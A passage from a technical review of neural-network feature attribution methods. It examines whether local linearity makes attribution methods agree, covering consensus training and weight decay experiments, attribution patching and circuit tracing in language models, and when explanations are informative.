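They found no systematic increase and concluded that consensus training does not corrupt the explanations. This conclusion fits the results for Bank Marketing and Electricity, where 11 of the 12 figures fell and the other stayed at zero. On California Housing, five of the six figures rose, mostly by small amounts, but the figure for SHAP more than doubled, from 8.7% to 20.4%. The network also lost the largest share of its advantage over a linear model on this dataset when trained for consensus.

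The check can only detect attributions that highlight features irrelevant to the network's task. A method that highlighted the same five real features in the same order for every input would get a perfect score.

### The version of Integrated Gradients

Integrated Gradients normally multiplies the average gradient by each feature's distance from the baseline. Schwarzschild and colleagues describe it only as an average gradient, and it is unclear whether their software included this multiplication.

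For the linear function f(x1, x2) = 3x1 + x2 at the input (0.1, 2), the gradient and the average gradient from a zero baseline are both (3, 1), so their correlation is 1. Integrated Gradients multiplies the average gradient by the input, which gives (0.3, 2), and the correlation with the gradient becomes −1. Consensus training would then penalise an exactly linear function as heavily as possible.

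The results suggest that the experiments computed Integrated Gradients without multiplying by the difference between the input and the baseline. In the random-feature check, Integrated Gradients behaved like the gradient rather than gradient times input. Multiplication lets random features into the top five because it gives a real feature with a value near the baseline a score near zero, however much the network depends on that feature. The 87% agreement between the gradient and Integrated Gradients before any consensus training also fits this explanation.

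If so, both methods in the loss measure slopes, and the rise from 87% to 96% does not show that slopes and contributions came closer together. The gain between SmoothGrad and LIME may not show it either, because LIME can behave like a slope method on tabular data. On the home-equity data described earlier, its scores for a logistic regression almost reproduced the model's coefficients. Agreement between LIME and SHAP is better evidence, and it rose with λ on all three datasets.

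### The weight decay comparison

Schwarzschild and colleagues measured linearity with the plane-fit error described earlier, which fell on the Electricity dataset as λ rose. The contours in their maps of the logit also often became straighter. Consensus training therefore seems to make networks more linear.

They then asked whether any training that makes a network more linear would also make the methods agree. They trained networks without the consensus term and raised the weight decay coefficient instead. The plane-fit error on Electricity fell by a similar amount, but they found "near-zero improvement" in agreement. They therefore rejected the hypothesis that linearity implies more consistent explanations.

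This inference has several weaknesses that the paper does not discuss. The most serious is that the error is in logit units, and the paper describes no correction for the size of the logits. As shown earlier, halving a logit halves the error without changing the function's shape. It also leaves all six agreement scores unchanged, provided the methods explain the logit, because those scores use only the order and signs of the features. If weight decay had only shrunk the logits, we would therefore expect a lower error with unchanged agreement.

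The same problem affects the error curve for consensus training, since a less accurate network may be less confident and so have smaller logits. The contour maps are more convincing, because rescaling a logit cannot straighten its contours. But the published maps compare different values of λ, not different amounts of weight decay.

It is also doubtful that most of the weight decay settings did much. The networks trained with AdamW, a standard training algorithm that, in common software, multiplies every weight at each step by

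1 − (learning rate × weight decay coefficient).

The learning rate started at 0.0005. With batches of 64 examples, 30 passes through the Electricity data take about 13,500 steps. If the learning rate stayed constant and nothing else moved the weights, they would shrink by these amounts over the whole of training:

| Weight decay coefficient | Shrinkage from decay alone | Accuracy on Electricity |
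|---|---|---|
| 0.0002 | 0.1% | 81.3% |
| 0.002 | 1.3% | 81.2% |
| 0.02 | 13% | 81.6% |
| 0.2 | 74% | 76.9% |

Raising the coefficient from 0.0002 to 0.002 could hardly change the network, so it could hardly change how well the attribution methods agree. A coefficient of 0.02 is large enough to affect the scale of the outputs. In a network with three hidden layers and no bias terms, making every weight 13% smaller would cut the logits by about 42%. The classification loss counteracts this shrinkage, so the true effect was probably smaller.

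Only the coefficient of 0.2 clearly altered the network, and it lowered accuracy by over four percentage points, more than half of the network's advantage over the linear model. The altered network has probably learned something different from the data, so comparing it with the original no longer isolates the effect of linearity.

The plane-fit error is also a poor guide to gradients, as the earlier example of a wiggly line showed. Weight decay may have straightened the broad shape of the function without making the gradients around individual inputs more stable. The plotted comparison also covers only one dataset.

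### Which methods must agree on a linear function

Exact linearity guarantees agreement between some pairs of attribution methods but not others. As shown earlier, slopes and contributions can rank features in opposite orders even on an exactly linear function.

Take two slope-type methods, the gradient and an average of gradients over some region. Suppose no slope in that region differs by more than g from its value at the input. The average slope of each feature then also lies within g of the gradient. If two features have slopes of size a and b at the input, the methods can put them in different orders only if

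|a − b| ≤ 2g.

In the example network f(x1, x2) = x1 + 3·max(0, x2 − 0.5), the slopes for x1 and x2 at B = (0.5, 0.6) are 1 and 3, a gap of 2. Along the line from zero to B, the slope for x2 varies by 3, which is more than the gap, so the two features are not guaranteed to keep their order when the slopes are averaged. The average slopes are 1 and 0.5, so the order reverses. For a linear function, g is zero, so any two features with different slopes keep their order.

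The inequality also shows that there are two ways to raise agreement. One is to reduce g, which makes the network more linear. The other is to widen the gap between a and b. *Provable Robust Saliency-based Explanations* takes the latter approach, with a training method called R2ET that widens the gaps between feature scores and does not try to lower curvature. Its purpose is to keep rankings stable when the input changes, but wider gaps would help slope-type methods agree for the same reason. (Halving the logits halves both g and the gap, so it has no effect.)

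A wide enough gap between the weights can make slopes and contributions rank features the same way. For 3x1 + x2 at (0.1, 2), x1 has the larger slope (3 versus 1), but x2 has the larger contribution from a zero baseline (2 versus 0.3). Because x2's value is 20 times x1's, x1 makes the larger contribution only if its weight is more than 20 times x2's. This holds for 30x1 + x2, whose slopes are 30 and 1 and whose contributions are 3 and 2, so both measures rank x1 first. Both functions are linear, so linearity cannot account for the difference in agreement.

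This may explain the main result. Besides making networks more linear, consensus training may have made them rely more heavily on a few features, while weight decay did not. Schwarzschild and colleagues did not measure the gaps between scores, so the explanation is untested.

Contribution-type methods can agree without linearity. *InstaSHAP* (2025) argues that explainability research has confused two meanings of a "locally linear" model. It can mean a linear function that approximates the model near one input, or a model that adds up a separate, possibly curved effect for each feature. *InstaSHAP* calls the SHAP score a "height" because the score gives the level of a feature's effect, whereas the gradient gives its steepness.

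In an additive model, a feature's SHAP score changes with that feature at the same rate as the model's output. At B, with a zero baseline, the SHAP score for x2 is 3(x2 − 0.5), or 0.3. Its slope is 3, the same as the gradient. The two methods give different numbers at B, but both correctly describe the same curve.

The effect of linearity therefore depends on the pair of methods:

| Methods compared | What is enough for them to agree |
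|---|---|
| Gradient, SmoothGrad and average gradients | Linearity over the region they average |
| Integrated Gradients, occlusion and SHAP with one shared baseline | Additivity, even with curved effects |
| Gradient times input and Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline | Linearity along the line from zero to the input |
| A slope-type and a contribution-type method | Linearity is not enough |

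For the methods to agree, SHAP has to fill in absent features from the shared baseline. If it fills them in based on the features that are present, its scores also depend on the correlations between features.

Attribution methods can agree about a model even when its gradient is zero almost everywhere. XGBoost, a popular tree-based model, has this property because its output changes in steps. Schwarzschild and colleagues included it for comparison and report that attribution methods agree strongly about it on many tabular datasets, although they sometimes agreed more about consensus-trained networks.

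### The effect of weight decay on stability

Weight decay seems to make attributions more stable. Dombrowski and colleagues found that it made gradient attributions more stable under noise. Lin, Covert and Lee found the same for methods that remove features, including SHAP, LIME and occlusion, in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (2023).

The experiments used four datasets. One describes white wines by 11 features, few enough to calculate attributions from all 2,048 combinations of features. The others were MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Imagenette, with patches of each image as the features. On all four datasets, adding random noise to the inputs changed the attributions less when weight decay was stronger. Strong weight decay lowered accuracy on Imagenette, but accuracy changed little on the other three.

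Weight decay limits how quickly attribution scores can change, and the explanation does not involve linearity. As with the limit on Shapley values described earlier, the scores can change quickly only if the network's output does. The product of the norms of the layers' weight matrices limits how fast the output can change, and weight decay shrinks those norms.

Part of the improvement again comes from scale, because smaller outputs produce smaller scores and so smaller changes. But Lin and colleagues saw similar results on the wine data and MNIST when they compared attributions by correlation, which ignores scale, so a simple rescaling of the explained output cannot account for those results. A rescaling of the logits still could, if the methods explained probabilities. With two classes, for example, smaller logits keep the probabilities closer to 0.5, where the conversion from logits is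 nearly linear. The probabilities can then become more nearly linear in the input even if the logits are only scaled down.

These results are compatible with the near-zero effect on agreement, because weight decay can make each method's scores vary less from one input to the next while the methods still measure different things.

### Other training methods that change agreement

No replication of the weight decay comparison appears to have been published as of late 2026. Several related experiments have tested whether training can change agreement, but none varied linearity by itself.

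Jukić, Tutek and Šnajder (2022), in *Easy to Decide, Hard to Agree*, made attribution methods agree more on text classifiers by using two penalties that do not target linearity. A text network turns each word into a vector (its embedding), from which later layers compute a hidden vector that also reflects the surrounding words. Jukić and colleagues suspected that methods disagree because the hidden vectors in a sentence become too similar, which makes it hard to trace a prediction to individual words. Their "conicity" penalty pushes each hidden vector away from the sentence's average direction, and their "tying" penalty keeps it close to the embedding of its own word.

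They compared four contribution-type methods: DeepLIFT, Integrated Gradients and a SHAP variant of each. The table gives the average Pearson correlation between pairs of methods, over five training runs, for a recurrent network and for DistilBERT, a small transformer:

| Network | Task | Ordinary | Conicity | Tying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent | Subjective or objective | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.88 |
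| Recurrent | Sentiment of sentences | 0.65 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| Recurrent | Type of question | 0.52 | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| Recurrent | Sentiment of film reviews | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| DistilBERT | Subjective or objective | 0.31 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| DistilBERT | Sentiment of sentences | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.60 |
| DistilBERT | Type of question | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.53 |
| DistilBERT | Sentiment of film reviews | 0.36 | 0.42 | 0.51 |

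Tying raised agreement in all eight cases, and conicity raised it in five. Neither lowered the F1 score, a common measure of classification performance, by more than 0.03. In the recurrent network, DeepLIFT and its SHAP variant agreed perfectly even without a penalty, so the average includes one pair that could not improve.

Tying could also have made the networks more linear as a side effect. If every hidden vector equalled its word's embedding, that part of the network would copy its input, which is a linear operation. Conicity does not have this effect, and its gains were less consistent. Jukić and colleagues did not measure how linear the outputs were, so their results do not show whether linearity contributed.

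Jukić and colleagues found that the methods agreed least on the inputs where the network seemed smoothest. They called an input easy if the network classified it correctly after each of five training passes, and ambiguous if it did so after only two or three. Average agreement was between 0.24 and 0.34 on easy inputs and between 0.36 and 0.50 on ambiguous ones. Easy inputs also tended to have shorter gradients, which they interpret as low curvature. But the length of a gradient measures how steep a function is, not how much it bends, so the finding does not show that methods agree less where a network is more linear.

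*A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* (2025) tried using adversarial training to make different methods' explanations more consistent for models that predict students' results. The training produced sparser explanations, which concentrate on fewer features, but only in certain settings. This would fit the idea that wider gaps between features help methods agree, although adversarial training also changes curvature.

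Training a network to improve its attributions under one method can also fail to improve them under another. Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024), in *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, trained a film-review classifier so that its attributions would match the words people had marked as relevant. They scored the match from 0 to 100, with random attributions scoring about 50. When they trained on the top layer's attention weights, the match for those weights rose from 35.6 to 78.6, but the match for gradient times input barely changed, from 50.7 to 50.6. The training changed the top layer's attention, but the classifier apparently still relied on the same words as before.

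Ferreira and colleagues got a broader change by forcing the attribution loss to stay low and using attention weights combined across all layers. The match for those combined weights rose from 27.9 to 89.1, and for gradient times input it rose to 67.6. The F1 score on film-review sentences fell from 93.0 to 90.8.

*Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025) describes a similar limit in language models trained to give explanations that match the attributions for their answers. The match improved mainly when measured with the attribution method used in training. Across 10,880 questions, LIME and Integrated Gradients ranked the same candidate explanation highest only about a fifth of the time.

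Consensus training improved agreement even between methods that were not in its loss, so it must have changed more than the attributions of the trained pair. The improvement could come from linearity, wider gaps between features, or both.

### An experiment that could settle the question

A better test would change how linear a network is while keeping its accuracy and output scale fixed. COMPAS, the dataset of criminal defendants described earlier, would be a good place to start. A logistic regression and a neural network both reached 84% accuracy on it, so a network there can probably be made linear without losing accuracy. The dataset also has only seven features, few enough to compute exact Shapley values.

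Researchers could train one network f on COMPAS and find the linear function g that best fits its logit across the data. They could then build a series of models

f_t(x) = g(x) + t·(f(x) − g(x)),

with t between 0 and 1. At t = 1 this is the original network, and at t = 0 it is exactly linear. The linear part never changes. Any change in the gradient between two inputs shrinks in proportion to t. If the linear fit accounts for 80% of the variance in the network's logit, then at t = 0.5 it accounts for about 94%. The researchers would need to check that accuracy stays near 84% throughout, and repeat the procedure with several networks.

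At each value of t, they would measure agreement separately within the slope-type methods, within the contribution-type methods, and between the two types. The mathematics already shows that at t = 0, methods of the same type agree completely if their settings match, while methods of different types agree only as well as the weights and feature values allow. How agreement changes at intermediate values of t is still unknown. Modest gains in linearity are worth having if agreement within each type rises steadily as t falls, but not if it barely changes until t is close to zero.

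The settings would have to match closely, as Sarpong and Commey recommend. All the methods should explain the logit, and the contribution-type methods should share a baseline. It would also help to subtract each feature's average from its values, as Koenen and Wright did in some of their simulations, because a baseline of zero is then the same as a baseline of average values.

Measured agreement also depends on which measure is used. Jukić and colleagues give the example of two methods that both give a high score to the word "great" in a film review and tiny scores to the other six words, but rank those six in opposite orders. The Pearson correlation is 0.99, but Kendall's rank correlation, which compares the order of every pair of words, is −0.43. A study that reports only a rank correlation could therefore miss a real improvement in agreement, and reporting both kinds of measure would avoid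 this.

One could also split f − g into curved effects of single features and interactions between features, and shrink each part separately. Shrinking the interactions should make Integrated Gradients, occlusion and SHAP agree more closely, while shrinking the curved effects should not. For independent features, Herbinger and colleagues prove a formula that helps measure the interactions. Each feature contributes the output variance that disappears when it is averaged out, minus the variance it explains by itself. The sum of these contributions equals the average squared distance between the features' pure and full effects.

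Researchers could then place consensus-trained and weight-decayed networks on the same scale by comparing how much attribution methods agree on each network with how much they agree on an equally linear model f_t. If the methods agreed more on the consensus-trained networks than on equally linear models, something other than linearity would have to explain the difference, and the first thing to measure would be the gaps between feature scores.

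## Local linearity in language models

Most of the evidence so far comes from networks that classify tables and images. Language models, by contrast, have no exactly linear regions of any size, and their input is text, which cannot change by a tiny amount.

### Why a transformer has no linear regions

A transformer language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up an embedding for each one. A stack of layers updates these vectors, and the model ends with one logit for every possible next token. Three of the operations inside a layer are nonlinear:

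- Attention moves information between tokens. An attention head scores how well a "query" vector at one token matches a "key" vector at each of the others, converts the scores into weights that add up to 1, and averages the tokens' "value" vectors with those weights.
- Normalisation divides each vector by a measure of its own size.
- The MLPs, blocks of ordinary hidden units, mostly use smooth activation functions such as Swish, x·sigmoid(x), which bend gradually.

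Each ReLU multiplies its input by 1 or 0, and these multipliers stay fixed within a linear region. A transformer also multiplies vectors by factors computed from the input, but these factors change whenever the input does. Putting ReLUs back into the MLPs would not restore the linear regions, because attention would still multiply input-dependent values by input-dependent weights.

What counts as a nearby input is also less obvious, because tokens are discrete and cannot be changed slightly the way a pixel's brightness can. Researchers therefore replace a whole token, take a small step in embedding space, or change a vector inside the model. Real inputs only use the embeddings of actual tokens, so Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, considers the neighbourhood of an embedding less relevant for language models. However, attribution methods still depend on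 the points between those embeddings. Integrated Gradients follows a path through them, and using a gradient to predict the effect of swapping one word for another means extrapolating over the whole distance between two embeddings.

### Exact linear maps for a single input

Golden found a way to reproduce a language model's output for one input with an exactly linear map. Each operation in these models has the form A(x)·x, where A(x) depends on the input. For Swish, A is sigmoid(x). For normalisation, it is one divided by the vector's size, and for attention it contains the attention weights. Golden runs the model on an input, fixes every A at its value for that input, and computes the derivatives of the outputs with respect to the embeddings. This gives one matrix per token. Multiplying each matrix by its token's embedding and adding up the results gives the model's final vector, from which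 the model computes the logits.

The revised version of the paper, *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models*, reports a relative error below 10⁻¹³ for models with up to 14 billion parameters. Multiplying the ordinary gradient by the embeddings in the same way gives a result far from the output.

This exactness can hold even when the model is not linear around the input. For example, x² can be written as (x)·x. Freezing the first factor at 3 gives the map 3x, which correctly outputs 9 at x = 3 but gives 12 instead of 16 at x = 4. The frozen map has a slope of 3, while the slope of x² at x = 3 is 6. The ordinary first-order approximation around x = 3 uses the correct slope and gives 15 at x = 4, which is closer. Any function can be written as a similar product, since f(x) equals (f(x)/x)·x whenever x is not zero.

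Golden acknowledges this limit, calling the models "pointwise" linear in the revised paper and warning in the earlier version that the map becomes extremely different a short distance away. Finding a map that is exact at only one point is not evidence that a model is locally linear.

Freezing also requires choosing which factor to hold constant. For x1·x2 at (2, 3), holding x1 gives the map 2·x2 and credits the whole output of 6 to x2. Holding x2 gives 3·x1 and credits it all to x1. Both maps give the exact output at this point, so exact linear descriptions of the same prediction can disagree about which input gets the credit. The same choice arises in a language model's gated layers, which multiply two transformed copies of a vector. Golden freezes one copy, while *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) splits the credit equally, which would give 3 and 3 here.

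The maps can still be informative about what a model computed. For the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", the strongest output directions in Llama 3.2 3B's map correspond to plausible next words such as "most" and "first". Golden took a map computed for "The Golden Gate" and mixed its output into Qwen 3 8B's processing of "Here is a painting of the". The model continued the new prompt with the Golden Gate Bridge. The map evidently carried the concept over, but this does not show that one linear function describes the model on both prompts.

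### Attribution patching

Researchers often use activation patching to find out which parts of a model produced an output. They run the model on two prompts, for example one asking for Barcelona's country and one asking for Beijing's. They then repeat the first run with the activation of one component, such as an attention head or a single neuron, replaced by its value from the second run, and measure how much the output changes. Each replacement takes a forward pass, and Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion neuron activations for a 1,024-token prompt in a model with 70 billion parameters.

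Attribution patching estimates all of these effects together. If a component's activation is a in the first run and a′ in the second, and M is the output of interest, then

M(a′) − M(a) ≈ ∇M(a)·(a′ − a).

This is the first-order approximation again, and two forward passes and one backward pass are enough to compute it for all the components together. Apart from the sign, it is gradient times input applied inside the model, with the second prompt as the baseline.

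The estimate fails when attention is saturated, that is, when a weight is so close to 0 or 1 that its slope is nearly zero. If only one key changes, its attention weight is a sigmoid of its score. If that score falls from 6 to 0, the weight falls by 0.498, from 0.998 to 0.5. But the slope at 6 is only 0.0025, so the linear estimate of the fall is 0.015. Kramár and colleagues fix this by recalculating the attention weights exactly and using the gradient only for the rest of the model. For all queries and keys together, the fix takes less computation than two forward passes.

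They also found that attribution patching can miss important components whose effects nearly cancel. Suppose a component raises the output by 1.00 directly and lowers it by 0.90 through later layers, for a total effect of 0.10. If the gradient overestimates the second effect by 10%, the estimated total is 0.01, a tenth of the true value. To fix this, they block the gradient through one layer at a time and average the absolute values of the resulting estimates. On models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, plain attribution patching beat the other fast methods they tried, and with the two fixes it missed fewer important components.

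### Measured errors

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, compared attribution patching with activation patching on 14 combinations of model and task. They averaged the absolute error over the five components with the largest true effects and divided it by the range of the true effects. The error was between 7.4% and 68.7%.

They then added the second-order term ½ δ·Hδ, where δ is a′ − a and H is the Hessian of M with respect to the activation. A more expensive version splits the change into five steps and corrects each one. Some of the results, in percent:

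| Model | Task | Attribution patching | Second-order correction | Five-step correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | Comparing numbers | 7.4 | 0.6 | not tested |
| GPT-2 | Names | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Names | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 |
| Pythia-410M | Names | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Facts | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 |
| Pythia-410M | Facts | 68.7 | 65.6 | 64.4 |

(In the names task, the model has to work out which of two people received something.)

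On the names task, curvature accounts for most of the error in GPT-2 and Llama. In Pythia-410M, the activations change so much between the two prompts that a single correction overshoots. The corrections barely help on factual recall. This is surprising because averaging the gradient along the whole path from a to a′ would give the exact effect, for the same reason that Integrated Gradients scores add up to the change in output. Yet Integrated Gradients with ten steps had an error of 63.9% for Pythia-410M. Either the output changes too sharply along the path for ten points to capture, or something other than curvature makes the estimates differ from the measured effects.

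Most of the curvature seems to come from the layers after the component. Zhang and Wang compared the curvature of a neuron's own activation function with the curvature of the model's output with respect to that neuron. The output's curvature was 2 to 66 times as large, and the two were almost uncorrelated. They conclude that fixes based on local curvature are incomplete. This is consistent with the benefit of Kramár and colleagues' attention fix, because that fix applies to queries and keys, which feed directly into the attention weights.

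Rezaei Jafari and colleagues got closer to the true effects by replacing the exact gradient with the coefficients they get when they hold attention weights, normalisation and activation gates constant, much as Golden does. For the outputs of GPT-2 Large's MLPs on the names task, this raised the correlation with activation patching from 0.006 to 0.956.

The x² example suggests why this can work. Lowering x from 3 to 1 reduces x² by 8. The frozen slope of 3 predicts a reduction of 6, which is closer than the 12 predicted by the true slope of 6. The true slope is always better for a small enough step, but replacing an activation is often a large step. A coefficient can therefore be inaccurate for small changes and still predict the effect of a replacement well.

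In October 2026, Zhang, Zheng and Wang reported in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* that a few components account for most of the error in attribution patching, and that each component's error is similar across prompts for the same task. This makes it possible to measure a few components exactly and use the results to correct the others. It also means that a component's score can be consistent across prompts but wrong on all of them.

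### Attribution graphs

An attribution graph traces the internal steps that led to one output. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) builds one by first training a transcoder, a network that imitates the model's MLPs with millions of units, only a few of which are active at a time. Many of these units respond to a recognisable concept, and researchers call them features. These features are inside the model, unlike input features.

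For a given prompt, Ameisen and colleagues hold the attention weights and the divisors used in normalisation at their actual values, and add error terms to make up for the transcoder's mistakes. The resulting copy of the model has exactly the same outputs on that prompt. Before its activation threshold, each internal feature t receives the sum

Σ a_s·w(s→t)

over earlier features s, the token embeddings and the error terms. Here a_s is the activation of s and w(s→t) is a fixed weight. Each term in the sum is one edge of the graph.

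Gradient times input, Integrated Gradients and occlusion with a zero baseline would all give an edge the same score, because freezing the copy's nonlinearities makes the sum linear. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a model frozen in this way as "locally linear around that input", but only the frozen copy is linear. The original model's attention weights change with the input.

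Ameisen and colleagues tested how well the copy predicts the original by changing internal features in both and comparing the effects. One layer later, the effects in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4, and the differences grew considerably over further layers. The graphs were better at predicting which features matter to each other, as their influence scores had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effects of switching features off.

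Holding attention fixed also leaves unexplained why the model attended to one token rather than another. Given a text that mentions Aunt Sally and later ends with "Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Sally". The graph has a strong edge from the earlier "Sally" to the output, but it doesn't show why the model attended to that word. Ameisen and colleagues found many prompts for which this omission made the graph essentially useless.

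A follow-up by Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, partly fills this gap. An attention score is the product of a query and a key, so they write it as a sum over pairs of internal features, one from the query and one from the key. When they suppressed the features for an aunt's or uncle's name on the key side, the model suggested generic aunt names instead of "Sally".

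As with x1·x2, credit goes to pairs of features, so no single feature has a fixed effect. The pairs also explain only the raw attention score, while the attention weight depends on how that score compares with the scores of other tokens. The method also no longer treats the MLPs as linear, so its attributions may hold only for the specific prompt.

### Linear centroids

Walker, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *The Linear Centroids Hypothesis*, look for a model's features in its gradients instead of its activations. For any part of a network, they sum the gradients of all its outputs with respect to its input and call the resulting vector a centroid. They hypothesize that each feature the network uses corresponds to a direction among these centroids. The centroid is constant within each linear region of a ReLU network. It changes continuously in a transformer, so there it only approximately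 describes the model's behaviour near a given input.

Walker and colleagues tested this on GPT-2 Large, in which earlier researchers had found a neuron responsible for predicting the word "an". They took 256 points within 0.25 of an internal vector, manipulated each neuron in the layer and measured how much the centroids changed. The known neuron ranked at the 99.8th percentile, so about ten others in the layer of 5,120 scored at least as high. In Llama-3.1-8B, classifiers built on centroids also recognised true statements in new datasets better than those built on activations.

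These results suggest that slopes carry useful information, but Walker and colleagues did not measure how linear the models are. Adding up the gradients can also hide an input's effect. If one output is 3x1 and another is −3x1, their gradients cancel and the centroid is zero, although both outputs depend on x1.

### How stable attribution graphs are

In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (August 2026), Palit, Draye and colleagues built attribution graphs for linear probes. These probes are linear classifiers that detect a concept, such as toxicity, in a model's internal vectors. In Gemma-2-2B, starting around layers 8 to 12, graphs for adjacent layers had a Jaccard overlap of about 0.9, meaning that about 90% of the features in either graph were in both. This figure compares layers using one representative prompt per concept. Across different prompts, the graphs shared a core of features but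 differed in the rest.

Palit and colleagues also compared these graphs with ordinary ones that explain the next token. Removing the features found only in the toxicity graph lowered the toxicity score from 102.5 to 41.3 and never changed the next token. Removing those found only in the next-token graph changed the token every time but left the score at 101.8. The graphs differ because they explain different outputs, so the difference does not mean that either is wrong.

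*Prompt PerturbAItions* (2026) comes closer to testing stability across similar inputs. It compares graphs for altered versions of the same prompt by measuring how much each internal feature's activation varies. But a feature's activation can stay the same while its effect on the output changes, so this measure does not establish that the attributions are stable. The transcoder versions of the models stayed within 4.7 percentage points of the originals' accuracy.

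### Linearity and agreement between methods

As of late 2026, no published study appears to have both measured how linear language models are around their inputs and tested whether this predicts agreement between attribution methods. Jukić and colleagues came closest with their comparison of easy and ambiguous texts, described earlier, but they used only indirect measures of curvature. They think agreement is low on easy texts because small changes to these texts hardly affect the predicted probability, but a probability near 1 barely changes even if the logits are not linear.

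Zhang and Wang's data contain a more direct comparison, though for components inside a model. Attribution patching resembles gradient times input, and activation patching resembles occlusion, with both using the same baseline. The two patching methods would agree exactly if the output were linear in the activation. For 3,600 components of Pythia-410M, Zhang and Wang divided the size of the second-order term by the size of the linear estimate. This ratio had a rank correlation of 0.48 with the relative error of attribution patching.

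Curvature therefore predicted disagreement moderately well in this model. Some correlation was expected because the second-order term is part of the difference between the two methods. The comparison is also between components of one small model, so it does not show whether making a language model more linear would make attribution methods agree more.

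## Whether consistent attributions are informative

An attribution can be perfectly stable, and different methods can agree on it, without the user learning anything about the network. In the extreme case, a method highlights the same features for every input, and the random-feature check would not catch this if those features were real rather than random. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados et al., 2026) proposes a more general test, under which an explanation is informative if it rules out some behaviour on other inputs that the prediction alone allowed.

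### What counts as informative

Günther and colleagues represent the user's background knowledge as a class of functions that the model could be, such as all linear functions or all decision trees with at most three levels of splits. From the prediction at an input x, the user can rule out every function with a different output there. From the explanation, the user can then rule out every remaining function that would have received a different explanation.

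An attribution can eliminate a few functions and still tell the user nothing about the model's predictions on other inputs. For example, a decision tree's output changes in steps, so its gradient is zero at almost every input. Learning that the gradient is zero at x eliminates only the trees with a step exactly at x. For any finite set of other inputs, moving that step very slightly gives a tree that makes the same predictions on them and is not eliminated.

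The definition therefore uses the model's outputs on a random sample of other inputs. An explanation is informative if, with nonzero probability, it rules out some combination of outputs on that sample that the prediction alone allows. Repeating the prediction is not informative, although it is perfectly faithful to the model. The framework first appeared in August 2025 with a slightly stricter definition.

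The gradients of a decision tree are also as consistent as possible. They are zero almost everywhere, so they are stable, and SmoothGrad and gradient times input agree with them because averaging zeros or multiplying by zero gives zero.

### Linear and slightly noisy linear functions

Gradients are informative if the user knows that the function is linear. The gradient gives the weights and the prediction then gives the constant, so together they determine the function.

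Contributions can be as informative as slopes. For the earlier function 3x1 + x2 at the input (0.1, 2), the contributions from a zero baseline are (0.3, 2), and dividing them by the feature values gives the slopes, (3, 1). A user who knows the baseline and that the function is linear can reconstruct it from either the slopes or the contributions, even though the two rank the features in opposite orders.

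This no longer holds if the function can depart even slightly from a straight line. Günther and colleagues consider differentiable functions that stay within some distance ε of a linear one, and prove that the gradient is completely uninformative about them, however small ε is. For example, the earlier function x + 0.01·sin(1000x) stays within 0.01 of the line x, but its slope ranges from −9 to 11 depending on the point.

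SmoothGrad does much better on these functions. Stein's lemma implies that if the function stays within ε of a line wherever the noise lands, SmoothGrad's slope for each feature is within about 0.8·ε/σ of the line's slope. With ε = 0.01 and σ = 0.1, the difference is at most 0.08. So when a function's outputs are nearly linear, an average of gradients can be informative even if a single gradient is not.

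### Why a single gradient needs limited curvature

The main theorem on gradients extends this result to functions that need not be close to linear. A gradient is uninformative about differentiable functions in general, even if the user knows a limit on how steep the function can be. It becomes informative if the user also knows a limit on how fast the gradient can change.

Suppose a user wants to know a network's outputs at some other inputs, the nearest of which is a distance r from x. We can change any function g that has the right prediction at x so that its gradient there matches the reported one, while keeping its prediction at x and changing it only within a distance r of x. Its outputs at the other inputs stay the same, so the gradient rules out none of them.

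A limit on steepness does not prevent this. Suppose a function of one feature has an output of 0 at x = 0, its slope must stay between −1 and 1, and the reported slope at 0 is −0.5. The function can still match the rising line 0.5x at every other input the user cares about, even if the nearest is only 0.01 away:

1. From 0 to 0.001, it falls with a slope of −0.5, which leaves it 0.001 below the line.
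2. It then rises with a slope of 0.75, gaining on the line at a rate of 0.25, and rejoins it at 0.005.
3. It does the reverse on the other side of 0, and rounding the corners makes the slope continuous.

(The published proof makes the change with a sine wave, which can break the limit on steepness. In this example, the slope would reach about 1.5. Letting the function return to the line more slowly, as above, fixes the proof.)

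Suppose the user also knows that the slope changes at a rate of at most β = 2. The output at x = 0.1 must then lie between −0.06 and −0.04, by the first-order error bound. With only the prediction and the limit on steepness, it could have been anywhere between −0.1 and 0.1. The gradient narrows the range to a tenth of its original width and rules out the rising line.

Gradients are informative about a polynomial if the user knows limits on its degree and coefficients, but not in general. Without such limits, collecting more gradients does not help, because a function can fit any finite number of them by changing only in a small region around each input.

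### What the user has to know

A network's low curvature helps users only if they know about it. Günther and colleagues therefore suggest reporting the gradient together with a radius and a limit on how fast the gradient changes within that radius. They prove that this extra information makes gradients informative even when the user otherwise knows only a limit on steepness.

For a ReLU network, the region margin could serve this purpose. Within that distance of an input, the prediction and gradient at the input determine the network's output at every point. In the MNIST networks that Lee and colleagues measured, the typical margin was only 0.0006 after ordinary training and about 0.03 after the strongest margin training.

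Lower curvature widens the region over which a user can draw conclusions from a gradient, even if SHAP still ranks the features differently. Measures of agreement between attributions don't capture this benefit of local linearity. The benefit requires a guaranteed limit on curvature, but most of the curvature figures for trained networks are estimates at individual inputs.

The definition also does not measure how much the user learns. Any restriction on a region that random inputs can fall into is enough, so a gradient reliable within 0.0006 counts as informative, just like one reliable within 0.03. Günther and colleagues call informativeness necessary but not sufficient for a useful explanation, and leave measuring the amount of information to future work. Their framework covers only tabular data.

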